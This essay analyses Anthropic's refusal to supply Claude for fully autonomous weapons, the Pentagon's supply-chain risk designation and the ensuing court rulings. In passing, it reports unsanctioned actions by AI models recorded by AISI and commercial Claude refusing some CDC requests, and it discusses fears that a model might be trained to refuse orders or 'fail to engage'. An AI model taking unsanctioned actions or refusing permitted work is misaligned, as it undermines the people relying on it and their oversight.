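Amodei's case against supplying Claude for fully autonomous weapons has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Today's frontier systems are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved.
2. Mistakes in that role could kill American soldiers and civilians.
3. A company should not knowingly supply a product that puts them at risk.
4. Anthropic should therefore not supply Claude for this use now.

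The first premise is about reliability, whereas the general argument for restraint starts from unpredictability, but the two are close here. In an email to the Department on 15 January, Amodei said Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and edge cases are much the same as new situations. His public statement gives no error rates. Other evidence supports him indirectly, including the inconsistent crisis advice that Jensen and colleagues got from language models and the unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Neither study tested a model's ability to choose targets.

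The third premise is too strong, because every weapon puts people at risk. Anthropic accepted that risk in other cases, since its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. A more defensible premise is that a company should not supply a product that puts people at greater risk than the alternative does. Anthropic would then need to show that Claude would make more mistakes than soldiers, or at least that nobody can show it would make fewer. That may well be true of present models, but nobody has published the comparison.

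Anthropic withheld Claude from only one kind of weapon, and the Department went on using it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. A critic can ask why a model too unreliable to choose targets is reliable enough to help plan attacks. Anthropic could answer that officers check a plan before anyone acts on it, but that is a good answer only if they have time to check and don't simply approve whatever the model suggests. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed.

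### Human judgment and oversight

Amodei also wrote that without oversight, fully autonomous weapons "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" of professional troops, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today". This objection is that the weapons would judge badly, so a weapon that judged as well as the best soldiers would meet it. Such a weapon would not satisfy someone like Asaro, who thinks people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill.

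The demand for guardrails may go further. Lin notes that in January 2026 Amodei published an essay partly about the dangers of AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons. He called for "bright red lines" within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Greater accuracy would not remove that danger. If a president ordered troops to fire on protesters, some might refuse, but a perfectly reliable drone would hit every protester it was sent to kill. This reason for guardrails therefore passes the perfect-performance test. It is still not an objection to machine killing as such, because laws and technical controls on who can launch the drones might address it.

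Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". This statement shows how much the limits matter to the company but not why, since one of those values could be not selling unreliable products.

Taken together, Amodei's statements amount to a conditional objection to autonomous weapons and a worry about the control of force. He offered to help make the weapons work, which someone who thought them wrong in principle would be unlikely to do.

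### The designation and the court cases

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, and gave the Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

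Two courts heard the dispute because the formal designations relied on two statutes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the steps in the Washington case.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the designations; Anthropic hears the next day |
| 9 March | Anthropic goes to a district court in California and to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
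| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit |
| 18 November | The government opposes the request |

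The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. She pointed out that Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract draft on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designations, saying "we are very close here".

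The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. According to RedState, he reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse tasks, even "with noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions.

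The Department can therefore keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. It had set a deadline of 30 September for ending all Anthropic-related activities (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The government argues that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

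The Clearinghouse lists no settlement and describes the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, a claim that contradicts RedState's account of what the company had allowed.

### Unpredictability as a reason to exclude Claude

The Department also argued from unpredictability, but against Anthropic. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic could alter it during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" at the hearing on 19 May. In his September opinion, Katsas accepted that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

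Anthropic feared that Claude would attack when it should not. The Department feared that Claude would refuse when it was needed, which can also kill people.

The evidence for the Department's fear was thin. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also relied on a dispute about an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence as showing that Anthropic had said an operation would violate its terms. In the California case, however, both sides agreed that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

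The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. A delivered model is static, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new one before approving it. The remaining worry was that Anthropic might train a later version to refuse certain orders. That is possible, and tests could miss the refusals for the same reason they miss other behaviour in new situations.

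But the same is true of any supplier's model. As Lin noted, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI. If unpredictability alone justified excluding Claude, it would also justify excluding its competitors. The Department's case for treating Anthropic differently therefore has to rest on the company's willingness to build in refusals.

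### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" the standard term for AI contracts, and he told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. His verdict is not independent, because OpenAI was a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss.

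A technical safeguard could in principle do more than Anthropic's clause, which Anthropic had no means of enforcing. If software reliably blocked Claude or a competing model from issuing a firing command, nobody would have to trust the Department's promise. The strength of that protection would depend on who controls the software and can switch it off.

An "any lawful use" term lets the Department decide whether a weapon is reliable enough to use. Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09, the Department's own policy, sets a maximum failure rate. A supplier that accepts the term relies on the Department to test the weapon properly and to keep that policy in place.

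### Who is entitled to withhold a system

The most practical complaint about Anthropic's position is that the company published no threshold for reliability. The Department cannot tell from "not reliable enough" what evidence would lift the limit, so the limit could last as long as one based on principle. Anthropic could reply that the right standard depends on the weapon, and that joint research would have helped to set it. Amodei's email of 15 January also explained the proposed guardrails in detail, so the two sides may have discussed more than the public has seen.

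Even so, Anthropic could have proposed a test. For example, the contract could have lifted the limit for a given weapon after it completed 300 trials without a failure in each of ten named conditions, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1% in each. This would have given the Department specific figures and conditions to dispute. The Department published no threshold either.

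Hegseth and Trump objected that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. Amodei agreed that the Department makes military decisions. A company that declines to sell a product for one purpose does not stop a government from pursuing that purpose if it can buy elsewhere. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Department's freedom to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sides with the Department, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product that military missions depend on.

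That objection has force when an army has no quick substitute. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If so, that was a bad arrangement, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. A fixed limit that both sides know in advance is much less dangerous because the army can plan around it, as it could with a sensor that fails in every rainstorm.

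Elections also don't give everyone at risk a say, because civilians in the country where the Department fights did not vote for the President. They did not choose Anthropic either, so this is a reason for outside checks on both the government and the company rather than for trusting the company.

Anthropic's best claim to a say is that it knows its models, having trained them and seen them fail in ways that a customer may not have. But it doesn't know the Department's targets, the enemy's decoys or how often soldiers make mistakes in the same engagements, and it could not see how the Department used Claude. Judging whether a weapon is reliable enough takes both kinds of knowledge, so the rejected offer of joint research looks like a missed opportunity.

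A supplier's warning also deserves more trust than its reassurance, because companies gain from saying that a product is ready. Anthropic told the court that the measures against it could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. This potential loss does not prove that Anthropic was right, since a company may benefit from a reputation for caution, but it makes the warning harder to dismiss as a sales tactic.

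The last objection is that one company's refusal may only move the contract to another. Suppose the Department wants an autonomous weapon for 1,000 engagements. To take invented figures, Anthropic's system would attack the wrong target in 2% of them, a rival's in 3% and soldiers in 1%. If Anthropic supplies the system, the expected number of errors is 20. If it refuses, let *r* be the probability that the Department relies on soldiers instead of buying from the rival. The expected number is then:

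30(1 − *r*) + 10*r* = 30 − 20*r*

This is below 20 only if *r* is above 0.5. The Department was insisting on the same terms from everyone and OpenAI was ready to sign, so *r* was probably low in February. If the rival's system were as good as Anthropic's, any chance of stopping the deployment would reduce the expected errors.

A refusal may also influence other companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. But the court's ruling discourages other companies from refusing because, as Henderson warned, a contractor that rejects the Secretary's demands now risks a designation of its own.

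Anthropic's third premise concerns what a company should not knowingly supply, so it does not depend on this calculation. An engineer can likewise refuse to sign off on a bridge she thinks is unsafe, even if a colleague will sign instead. Refusing keeps her from taking part, although people will still drive over the bridge once her colleague signs.
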